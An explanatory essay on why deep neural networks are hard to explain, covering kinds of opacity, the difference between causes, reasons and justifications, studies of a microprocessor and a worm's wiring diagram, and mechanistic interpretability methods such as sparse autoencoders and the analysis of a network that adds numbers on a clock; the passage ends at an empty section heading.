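# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain: the black-box problem and the difference between a wiring diagram and a reason

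## What is inside a trained network, and what "why" can ask

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers choose the layout of the calculations, and a training procedure sets the numbers used in them. Such programs now recognise images, write text and computer code, and help courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices make decisions about people. The black-box problem is the difficulty of explaining why a network gives the output it gives. The name is a little misleading, because anyone who has a copy of the network can open the file and read every number in it. But the reader can rarely learn much from the numbers about how the network arrived at a particular answer, and can never confirm from them alone that the answer is right.

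Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far anyone can overcome this difficulty and what would count as overcoming it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people use the word "why" to ask for several different things.

### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, each of which holds one number at a time. The units are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. A network counts as deep if it has at least two hidden layers. Each connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. To compute its value, a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, often with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common function leaves positive totals as they are and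 replaces negative totals with zero, written max(0, z). Without the bend at zero, units would only multiply and add, and any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

A network small enough to work by hand shows all the parts. Suppose a bank scores loan applications from two inputs, income (x1) and debt (x2), with two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, −x1 + 2·x2)
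- score = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.5

The bank grants the loan if the score is above 0. Those three lines are the network's wiring diagram, the complete list of its units, connections and weights. It has six weights (1 and −1 into h1, −1 and 2 into h2, 2 and −1 into the score) and one constant, 0.5. The network is not deep, since it has only one hidden layer, and its hidden units can be described in plain English. Unit h1 measures how far income exceeds debt, and h2 measures how far twice the debt exceeds income.

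Suppose an applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 2, in the bank's unit of money. The first hidden unit gives max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, and the second gives max(0, −1 + 4) = 3. The score is 2·0 − 3 + 0.5 = −2.5, which is below 0, so the bank refuses her.

The seven numbers in this example are round numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but nobody picks the numbers in a working network. Zerilli explains in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) that programmers of older AI systems wrote down in advance how the system should respond to each set of conditions, while engineers who use machine learning set up a training regime and let the responses emerge from examples. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with the correct output. For a bank, the examples would be past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid.

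Suppose one step of training on the loan network uses the record of a borrower with an income of 1 and a debt of 2 who repaid in full. The network's score for her, −2.5, was too low. The training procedure calculates how much a small change in each weight would move the score. The weight from h2 to the score is −1, and h2 is 3, so changing the weight to −0.9 would raise the score to −2.2. Changing the weight from h1 to the score would not affect her score, because h1 is 0. The procedure slightly corrects every weight that affects her score, moves on to the next example, and repeats this until the errors across the whole set of examples stop shrinking.

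So no weight comes with a stated purpose. If a programmer had written the rule "refuse anyone whose debt exceeds her income", the applicant could ask the programmer what the rule was meant to achieve. Nobody chose the value of a trained weight. Training set it because, together with the values of all the other weights, it reduced the errors.

Large current models have the same ingredients in far greater numbers and a more elaborate layout. The published description of *Kimi K3*, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Parameters are the weights plus the other trained numbers, such as the 0.5 above. Reading one of Kimi K3's parameters every second would take about 89,000 years. The model uses only 104 billion of them to process any one fragment of text, because it divides much of its network into blocks called experts and, according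 to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), uses 16 of the 896 at a time. The French developer Mistral (2026) gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4.

### Opacity with every number in view

Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company had put Kimi K3's full set of weights online in July 2026 for anyone to download and modify, so secrecy cannot be what makes the model hard to explain.

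In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, and much later work builds on her distinction. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, restates them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. A bank that keeps its scoring formula as a trade secret is concealing it, and disclosure would solve that problem. An applicant who has the formula but cannot read it needs training or an expert's help. Cognitive mismatch remains even with disclosure and expertise. Burrell described it as a gap between the mathematics of optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends her typology to the governance of AI, keeps her practical point that each form needs its own remedy. For example, a law that forces a company to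 publish its weights greatly reduces concealment but does very little about mismatch.

Under a stricter definition, a system is opaque to a person who cannot understand its workings even with full access to them. This excludes concealment, which is a lack of access, but includes lack of training, so the same formula can be opaque to the applicant and clear to an expert. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, and adds that people who are competent to understand a machine in principle may still fail in practice because there are too many nodes and weights to examine.

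Zerilli gives a good reason not to attribute the whole difficulty to size. He grades systems by the access they allow. A system is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, stepping through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan network is fathomable. A model that adds up ten thousand factors, each multiplied by its own fixed number, is not, but Zerilli still counts it as intelligible because a person can inspect it piece by piece. For example, a clerk could look up the line for income and find that each extra unit adds 2 points for every applicant, whatever else is on the form.

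Even the tiny loan network has no such line. With debt fixed at 2, each extra unit of income adds 1 point to the score until income reaches 2. Between 2 and 4 it adds 3 points, because both hidden units are active, and beyond 4 it adds 2. Changing the debt moves these turning points, so how much income counts depends on the applicant's income and debt. A reader can tabulate the cases for two hidden units, but each additional hidden unit can add another bend, and in a deep network every layer bends what the previous layer has already bent.

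Deep networks therefore fall into Zerilli's lowest grade, the merely tractable. Every operation in them is well defined and computable, so he describes a network as a "mathematical glass box", but inspecting the operations does not reveal what the parts contribute to the result. He connects this with a worry that David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, raised in 1977. Marr thought that some phenomena arise from many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like that, any account shorter than the network leaves out something that matters.

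Zerilli then says that networks are, in a sense, opaque in principle, while large additive models are hard to follow only because human memory and attention are limited. His evidence supports a weaker claim about networks. He argues that disentangling the interactions of so many inputs is practically impossible, but what is practically impossible depends on the tools people have. The contrast between the two kinds of model holds up well. Whether the opacity of networks is permanent is a separate question, and a good deal of current research is based on the bet that it is not.

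### Four questions in one word

If the refused applicant asks the bank why, she may want to know what caused the output. Her debt exceeded her income, so h1 stayed at 0, while h2 came to 3 and lowered the score to −2.5.

She may care more about what would have changed it. The score would have been above 0 with the same debt and any income above 2.5, or with the same income and any debt below 0.875. A causal explanation covers both what produced an output and what would have changed it, but a person can know one without the other. A clerk with no access to the weights could find the income threshold of 2.5 by typing in different incomes and watching the result. A complete transcript of the applicant's own calculation, with its 0, its 3 and its −2.5, does not include that threshold.

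Her "why?" may also be the sort of question people put to each other. When someone turns down a request and is asked why, an account of their brain activity would be a strange reply, because the other person wants to hear their reasons. Philosophers separate two things that everyday speech treats as one, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a blood donor. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. When the donation van makes its monthly visit to his university, he gives blood for the first time, because he knows that the transfusion service will test his blood and notify him if he is a carrier. He could go to his doctor for a test, but he cannot be bothered.

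A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. John's is that giving blood will tell him whether he has the disease, and once a listener knows this, his visit to the van makes sense. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not it moved anyone (Babic and colleagues take the core of this wording from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon). John does badly by that standard, because he knows that a test at the doctor's would have told him just as much without putting patients at risk from his blood. Babic and colleagues allow that he had a good reason in one sense, since his plan suited his aim, but they conclude that on balance he had most reason to stay away from the van. The same consideration can be both a normative and a motivating reason, as when someone gives blood because hospitals need it.

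Causes must also be distinguished from motivating reasons. Babic and colleagues treat motivating reasons as causes of action, though they say their argument does not depend on this. Even if they are right, many causes are not reasons. The nerve impulses that moved John's legs towards the van helped cause the donation, but they were not anyone's reason for it. The value of 3 at h2 caused the refusal in much the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in a network could ever be a reason as well as a cause, meaning a consideration in light of which the system acted. If nothing could, the applicant's question about the system's reasons has no answer, although the people at the bank who chose to use the system had reasons and can state them.

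Finally, she may be asking whether the refusal was right. She then wants a justification, meaning normative reasons that show a decision or belief is acceptable. The bank could support its belief that she would probably not repay with records of how often people whose debts are twice their income have defaulted. To defend its decision, it would also have to show that refusing people on this basis is fair and lawful. Neither the default records nor the arguments about fairness are part of the network or the sum that ended in −2.5.

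The word "explanation" obscures these differences. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, notes that in machine learning it often corresponds to justification, as when someone explains how a model operates to justify a decision. She also separates questions about a model from questions about the world, using a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling as her example. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the player moves it to the nearest free square, and the board ends up sharply divided. Stating the rule is enough to explain how the simulation works, but explaining why real cities are segregated requires evidence that real residents' preferences work in the same way, and nobody tested this for years after Schelling published his model. Likewise, why people in the loan applicant's position fail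 to repay, if they do, is a question about borrowers, and a perfect account of the bank's network would not answer it.

Five positions on what explanations of deep learning can achieve differ largely in which of these questions they address. On the most sceptical view, a complete wiring diagram, however accurate, neither explains an output nor justifies it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computation that a trained network performs, believe they can find the mechanism within the network's numbers and describe it in terms a person can follow. Others would rely on something simpler than the network, either an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow, or a post hoc explanation, a simplified account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Zerilli defends explanation by reasons, using what the philosopher Daniel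 Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by automated decisions have a claim to a justification, and that a reliable model that has one can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

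## Why a complete map of the connections neither explains nor justifies an output

Engineers who have a network's weights can record the value of every unit while the network processes an input, and can rerun the calculation as often as they like. On the most sceptical view of explaining deep learning, this information still doesn't show how the network gets from its input to its output in terms a person could grasp, or whether the output is right. The argument for the first claim depends on what researchers can extract from a network, so better tools could one day overturn it. The argument for the second does not depend on tools, and it applies even to a network with only a few units.

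### Whether a trained network has a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students on a deep learning course come to understand those lines. Researchers can look up any of the trained network's millions of weights, but nobody can explain how it distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

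Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand a system only when they have a compact description of it, "at least so far", though they allow that somebody may find a way to reason about systems that have none. Tic-tac-toe has a compact description, because a player who follows just three rules never loses, even though a game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a comparable list for the board game Go, although people have long tried to distil it into instruction books. However many rules a Go player has learned, the ones she has not learned still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Narrowing the possibilities doesn't help much either. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at about 10^1600, so a rule that eliminated half of them would leave 5 × 10^1599.

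Lillicrap and Kording expect capable networks to be more like Go, because most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, and much of what there is to know about the world is unrelated details. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts do not follow from any general principle, so a person or machine that knows them must have stored them separately. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken networks were incomprehensible to people.

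Temperature and pressure describe a gas very well, even though it contains vastly more atoms than a network has weights. Lillicrap and Kording, who compare a gas with the brain, argue that this short description works because the atoms are all alike and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. Much the same is true of trained weights, since each has its own value and its own history of corrections.

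They think people can instead understand the recipe: the layout of the network, the measure of error that training reduces, the rule for correcting the weights, and the source of the data. Someone who knows the recipe can build variants of the network and make useful predictions about them. This is a reasonable claim about engineering, but the recipe doesn't help the refused loan applicant much, because it explains how the bank came to have a network of this kind but not why this one gave her −2.5. The same recipe applied to another bank's records would produce different weights and perhaps a loan.

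Researchers have set different standards for what a compact description must do. Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding one, saying that a useful language for describing trained networks would let engineers write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training it. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, had already remarked that researchers knew everything about artificial networks and still lacked a meaningful understanding of them, but they proposed an easier test, from the physicist Richard Feynman. A person understands a set of equations if she can say something about the solutions without solving them. The loan network meets this test easily, because anyone who studies its three lines can see, without calculating a score, that extra income never lowers a score and extra debt never raises one. Gao and Ganguli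 could list a few such results for deep networks, such as how the complexity of the functions they compute grows with the number of layers. But these results concern deep networks in general and do not distinguish a network that recognises cats from one that refuses loans.

The argument also infers rather quickly that the network is obscure because the world is complex. Nobody can shorten a dictionary to one page without losing most of its entries, but a child can understand how it works, because the words are in alphabetical order with their meanings beside them. Similarly, a network's facts about balloons may be impossible to compress while the procedure that retrieves them is simple. Even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that nobody can briefly summarize everything a capable network has stored, it might still be possible to explain how the network got from one photograph to the word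 "balloon", which may have involved only a small part of what it stored. They say that a meaningful understanding of an ImageNet network may eventually prove possible, and that researchers might instead look for a proof that it is impossible, which they don't claim to have.

### Marr's two types of theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had an earlier version of the same worry. He thought that for some problems, a scientist can first state what a system computes and why, and then separately choose a procedure for computing it. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. The mathematics is the same whether a computer calculates the transform step by step or an optical device performs it with light. Marr called this kind of account a Type 1 theory.

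A Type 2 theory describes many processes acting at once when no simpler statement captures their joint effect. Marr suggested protein folding as an example. A long chain of amino acids moves about in a fluid while many forces act on it. Only a few of the interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the interactions may be crucial at some stage. A simplified theory has to ignore some of them, and it fails when one of those becomes important. The most promising studies of the time therefore modelled the chain and its surroundings in detail and ran the simulation until the shape settled.

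Zerilli puts deep networks in this second category, which matches the lowest of his three grades of access. They are tractable, but neither intelligible nor fathomable. His table lists human beings in the same row. People routinely explain their decisions to each other without being able to follow what happens in each other's brains, and Zerilli builds his case for explaining networks by reasons on that fact.

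Marr called the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 theories a spectrum. He warned that a researcher can never be quite sure whether a problem has a Type 1 theory, because failing to find one does not show that none exists. A large, clumsy program that solves a problem may even hide the theory, because many small administrative decisions obscure the few that matter. Saying that a deep network has only a Type 2 theory therefore means that nobody has found a Type 1 theory so far, though someone may find one later.

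### A microprocessor and a worm

This is hard to test on a deep network because nobody knows in advance what the right explanation would look like. Engineers do know this for a microprocessor, because they designed it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore treated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, as if it were an animal's brain. Another team had stripped the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. The map was good enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the data.

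Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others prevented every game from starting. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled, so a researcher might have concluded that a particular transistor was responsible for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations such as addition and have no special connection with any game.

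The other methods did not do much better. The switching of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel shown on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with it. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which collects the results of sums, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but did little to explain how the chip processes information.

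Yet undergraduates learn a short and satisfying explanation of the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, perhaps stores the result, and repeats. The study is therefore good evidence that a complete map and a lot of data do not amount to understanding, but it is no evidence that a short description doesn't exist. If anything, it supports Marr's warning, since a whole range of methods failed to find a Type 1 theory that did exist. Jonas and Kording also concede that their test was narrow. They recorded only the start-up of three games, and they think that disabling transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. They add that a correct guess about the structure would be fairly easy to test, and researchers who claim to have reverse engineered networks have worked largely by making and testing such guesses.

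Biologists have worked for decades on the nervous system of the microscopic roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons in its hermaphrodite form. A 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, describes this nervous system as completely mapped, but adds that the pattern of connections does not predict how the system as a whole produces behaviour.

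In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well a worm's wiring diagram predicts the way signals travel between its neurons. In 113 living worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded which others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head, and then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but the diagram predicted the size of the responses very badly, with a score below zero on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was still poor after the team adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements as closely as possible. One reason is that the worm's neurons also release chemicals that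 drift to cells they have no connection with. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the responses were somewhat closer to what the wiring predicted.

The microprocessor is a better comparison for the black-box problem than the worm. The worm's map leaves out the strength of many connections, often whether they excite or inhibit, and all of the drifting chemicals, so it does not predict what happens. An artificial network's wiring diagram includes everything that affects the output. Anyone who runs it will get the network's answer, but people still don't understand the network.

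The worm's wiring diagram has still been useful. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) takes the view that wiring diagrams may not be sufficient for understanding a nervous system but are probably necessary. In *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles*, Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver (2016) found that the more neighbours two of the worm's neurons share, the more likely they are to connect. Grouping neurons by their common neighbours gave a simple layout of modules that the team calls "intuitive to understand". But the layout did not show what the modules were for, so the team simulated signals passing through them to find likely roles, such as amplifying a signal or coordinating movement.

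### Replies from Lindsay and Sullivan

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) responds to Lillicrap and Kording. She grants that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of every trained network, but she thinks it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values.

Lindsay is probably right, but a shorter description is not necessarily a clearer one. A description a tenth as long as Kimi K3's list of parameters would still contain 280 billion numbers, and the shrunken ImageNet networks were far smaller than the originals but no clearer. Her stronger point is that neuroscientists usually want a simplified story about the steps a system goes through, one that drops most of the detail but lets them think the process through and predict the results of new experiments. For example, they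 describe the part of the brain that recognises objects as untangling images. Activity patterns for different objects start out mixed together, and each region along the pathway separates them a little more. That description suggests experiments, even though nobody could build a visual system from it.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that rough descriptions of this sort can be useful, but they deny that a compact description could do the network's job in a complicated domain. So the two sides disagree less about networks than about whether an explanation has to be able to replace the thing it explains. In most sciences it doesn't have to; a geologist, for example, can explain an earthquake without being able to cause one.

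Lindsay acknowledges a drawback of the looser standard. She writes that complicated systems may be hard to understand "but they are easy to find stories in", and that scientists cannot rely on the feeling of having understood, because a false story can produce it too. She proposes deriving a prediction from each story and testing it. Someone who believes in the Donkey Kong transistor, for instance, would predict that other programs can run without it, and would soon find one that can't. Artificial networks are well suited to this kind of testing, since researchers can observe and alter every part of them. Researchers therefore can't blame a failed explanation on unrecorded parts of the network, an excuse neuroscientists often use.

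Sullivan agrees that deep networks are opaque but denies that this is what limits scientists who want to learn about the world from them. Scientists use partly opaque models all the time. A climate model, for example, may have to calculate factorials (the factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), which a programmer can do in more than one way. The climate scientist doesn't need to know which way the programmer chose, because the result is the same and the choice has nothing to do with the climate. But the scientist does need evidence that the model's workings correspond to something in the climate. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

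One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records more accurately than competing models. On her account, a psychiatrist who hoped to learn about schizophrenia from it would mainly need evidence that the patterns in the records reflect causes of the illness.

Opacity still seems to matter, though. Sociologists could test whether Thomas Schelling's model of segregation fits real cities because they could read its rule and look for the same preference in real residents. The psychiatrist needs at least a rough idea of which patterns the network relies on before she can check whether they are related to the disease. The reply also doesn't help people whose question is about the model itself, such as the loan applicant. Sullivan sets that question aside, so a sceptic can accept nearly everything she says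 and still hold that the wiring diagram does not explain the loan refusal.

### Whether anyone could state the network's rule in full

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) observes that deep networks are commonly called opaque, but the source of their opacity is less clear. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity and asks which of five common properties of these networks are enough to produce each. The answer matters because different sources would call for different remedies. If the opacity comes from the number of facts a network has stored, as Lillicrap and Kording believe, no tool will remove it. But a method for untangling interactions between inputs would help if Zerilli is right that those interactions are the source.

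Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, finds the source in language and is more pessimistic than either. He recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire, which later generations decide is useless. A full list of a network's weights is like that map. Any account that people can use has to be smaller than the network, so it must leave something out.

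Demichelis then argues that the missing part can never be filled in. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. One of them points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, or a rabbit in a certain position, and the pointing does not settle which. Demichelis thinks image classifiers are in the same situation. He cites one that classified snowy landscapes as wolves. Every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow, so the label "wolf" fitted the snow as well as it fitted the animal.

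Demichelis draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that more rules would not help. Anyone who applies a rule must interpret it, and if the interpretation is another rule, that rule must be interpreted too, and so on without end. In practice, people learn words from examples and corrections, and cannot state a complete rule for using them. Engineers turned to machine learning because nobody could write down the rules for recognising a cat. Demichelis concludes that looking for those rules inside the trained network is a mistake, and that it makes no sense to ask why a certain neuron gives a certain result and how that affects a decision.

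Demichelis's argument is convincing against anyone who hopes for a complete verbal definition of what a network counts as a cat, but it does not show that a network's outputs cannot be explained. Wittgenstein's regress concerns what makes a use of a word correct, whereas a network's arithmetic runs without anyone interpreting it. The weights and the photograph fully determine the output. Many smaller questions also have definite answers. A researcher who wonders whether a classifier responds to wolves or to snow can paste the wolf onto a lawn and see if the label changes. This test gives a partial causal explanation, which may be all that someone deciding whether to use the classifier needs. Demichelis wants people to keep producing partial interpretations, especially where systems discriminate against groups who already suffer injustice, though he expects to learn more from a system's outputs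 than from its mechanism.

### The same sums under a different label

Changing one label in the loan network shows why a complete map of the connections doesn't justify an output. In the original example, the second input was the applicant's debt. Suppose instead that it is a number that rises with the share of residents on her street who belong to an ethnic minority. Her income is still 1, and her street's number is 2. All the weights and sums are the same as before, so the score is again −2.5 and the bank refuses her.

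When the input was her debt, the bank could begin to build a decent defence of the refusal from its records of past defaults. When the input was her street, the bank turned her down because of her neighbours' ethnicity, which it cannot defend. Yet the wiring diagram is exactly the same in both cases, so if it justified the first refusal it would also justify the second, and it plainly doesn't. Any justification for the first refusal must therefore come from something other than the diagram.

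A diagram would normally come with its inputs labelled, and the labels would make the two loan networks look different. Zerilli makes a related distinction, taken from David Leslie, between a formal explanation, which covers the operations, and a semantic one, which makes clear what each part does in producing the output. But labels do not justify an output. Suppose banks in two towns use the debt version, with the same weights and labels. In one town, people with debts twice their income usually default. In the other, a local employer guarantees their loans, and they nearly always repay. The bank in the first town has good grounds for believing that the applicant will not repay, and the bank in the second has none.

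A labelled diagram can still be useful evidence for or against a decision. An applicant's lawyer who learned that the second input was the ethnic make-up of the street, and saw from the weights that a higher number can only lower the score, would have a strong case against the bank. A diagram could also help the bank justify a decision by confirming that the network uses the factors the bank claims it does. Both uses require something outside the diagram, such as a law against discrimination or a record of past loans.

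The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew the general distinction in 1956, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He argued that saying someone knows something places her state in the "logical space of reasons", the space of justifying and being able to justify what one says, rather than describing that state empirically. The step from "h2 is 3" to "the score drops by 3" is arithmetic, while the step from "people with debts like hers often default" to "the bank should refuse her" belongs to the space of reasons because someone can challenge it. The applicant might reply that the records are ten years old, or that her debt is a student loan that she repays only when she can afford to, and no amount of detail about the weights would answer these objections.

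## The view that the mechanism can be found and stated

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability accept much of what sceptics say about the raw list of weights, and think the list describes the network in the wrong terms. Undergraduates learn how the MOS 6502 chip works by studying its registers, instructions and memory rather than its transistors one by one. These are bigger than a transistor and smaller than a program such as Donkey Kong. If trained networks also have parts of an intermediate size, someone who finds them could explain an output in a paragraph.

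The proposed parts of the mechanism are features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something identifiable, such as Texas or an opening quotation mark. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that carries out an identifiable step, such as getting from a city to its state. Nobody designs these parts, so supporters of the view have to find them in trained networks and show that the outputs depend on them.

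### Why single units mislead

The obvious place to look for a feature is a single unit. This seemed to work in early image classifiers, where some units appeared to stand for the colour red or a vertical edge (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). In language models, a typical unit is active for several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

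Suppose a network has only two units but must represent cats, cars and poems. The units take the values (1, 0) on text about cats, (0, 1) on text about cars, and (1, 1) on poems. A researcher who watches only the first unit sees it respond to cats and poems, and can't tell what it represents. The two units together identify the topic, as long as cats and cars rarely appear in the same text. If they often did, (1, 1) could mean either a poem or a text about both cats and cars. Superposition therefore suits a network that must represent many things, only a few of which appear at a time.

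To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse dictionary. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, is trained to rebuild the first network's activity by adding up as few patterns as it can from a long list. In the example, it could rebuild (1, 1) perfectly as one poem, or as one cat plus one car. A penalty on the number and strength of the active patterns favours the poem, which uses one pattern instead of two. The autoencoder learns the patterns during training, and a researcher then reads the passages that activate each one and gives it a label.

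An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network but not what the network does with it. A transcoder goes further, and to see how, it helps to know the layout of a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of ordinary units like those in the loan network, which process the information at each word. A transcoder receives the same input as a layer of ordinary units and learns to produce the same output, so its features can take the place of those units. Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which a feature at one layer can also contribute to the output of every later layer:

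- feature activity at layer L: a_L = f(E_L · x_L)
- rebuilt output of layer L: ŷ_L = D_1 · a_1 + D_2 · a_2 + … + D_L · a_L
- training minimises: the sum of (ŷ_L − y_L)² over all layers, plus λ times a penalty on active features

Here x_L is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, y_L is the layer's true output, E and D are tables of trained weights (with a separate D for each pair of layers), and f sets anything below a threshold to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The largest version has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one word.

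### Adding numbers on a clock

One of the first clear successes came from a network small enough to study without a dictionary. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers, but no instructions for adding. They then studied its weights and activity and concluded that it turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and reads off the hour the total points to.

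A 12-hour clock illustrates the method. Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so 8 + 7 should give 3.

1. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7.
2. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total. The cosine is cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The sine is sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock.
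3. Every possible answer c gets a score, cos(a + b − c), which equals cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c. In this case the score is just the sine of c's angle. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1. The highest score wins.

The network needs no separate rule for passing 12, because 450° and 90° are the same direction.

The right answer, 3, leads the wrong answers 2 and 4 by only 0.13, and on a clock with 113 hours the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. Adding another hand that turns five times as fast, 150° for each hour, widens this lead. The new hand also gives 3 a score of 1, but it gives 2 and 4 a score of −0.87. When the scores from both hands are added, 3 has 2 points, 2 and 4 have none, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, have 1, so the lead grows to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has five such hands, which turn by 14/113, 35/113,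 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full circle each time the number increases by 1.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed this because the activity of many units rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. That was only suggestive, since some of the microprocessor's transistors tracked the brightness of a pixel they had no direct connection with, so they intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%. When they replaced the values of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values computed from a simple trigonometric formula for each unit, the error rose by 3%, but the network got as many sums right as before.

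The account also explained a puzzle about training called grokking. Networks like this one soon get all the training sums right but still fail on new ones. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the examples, they suddenly get the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the angle method had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since offered a theory of how training reliably arrives at these angles from random starting weights.

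This meets Lillicrap and Kording's demanding standard, because a programmer could write the method down directly without training anything. It also looks a lot like one of Marr's Type 1 theories, in which the mathematics can be stated separately from the machinery. But clock addition was bound to have a short description, whatever the network did. The open question was whether training would settle on a method that people could recognise. With cats and balloons, nobody knows in advance that a short method exists. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

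### From Dallas to Austin

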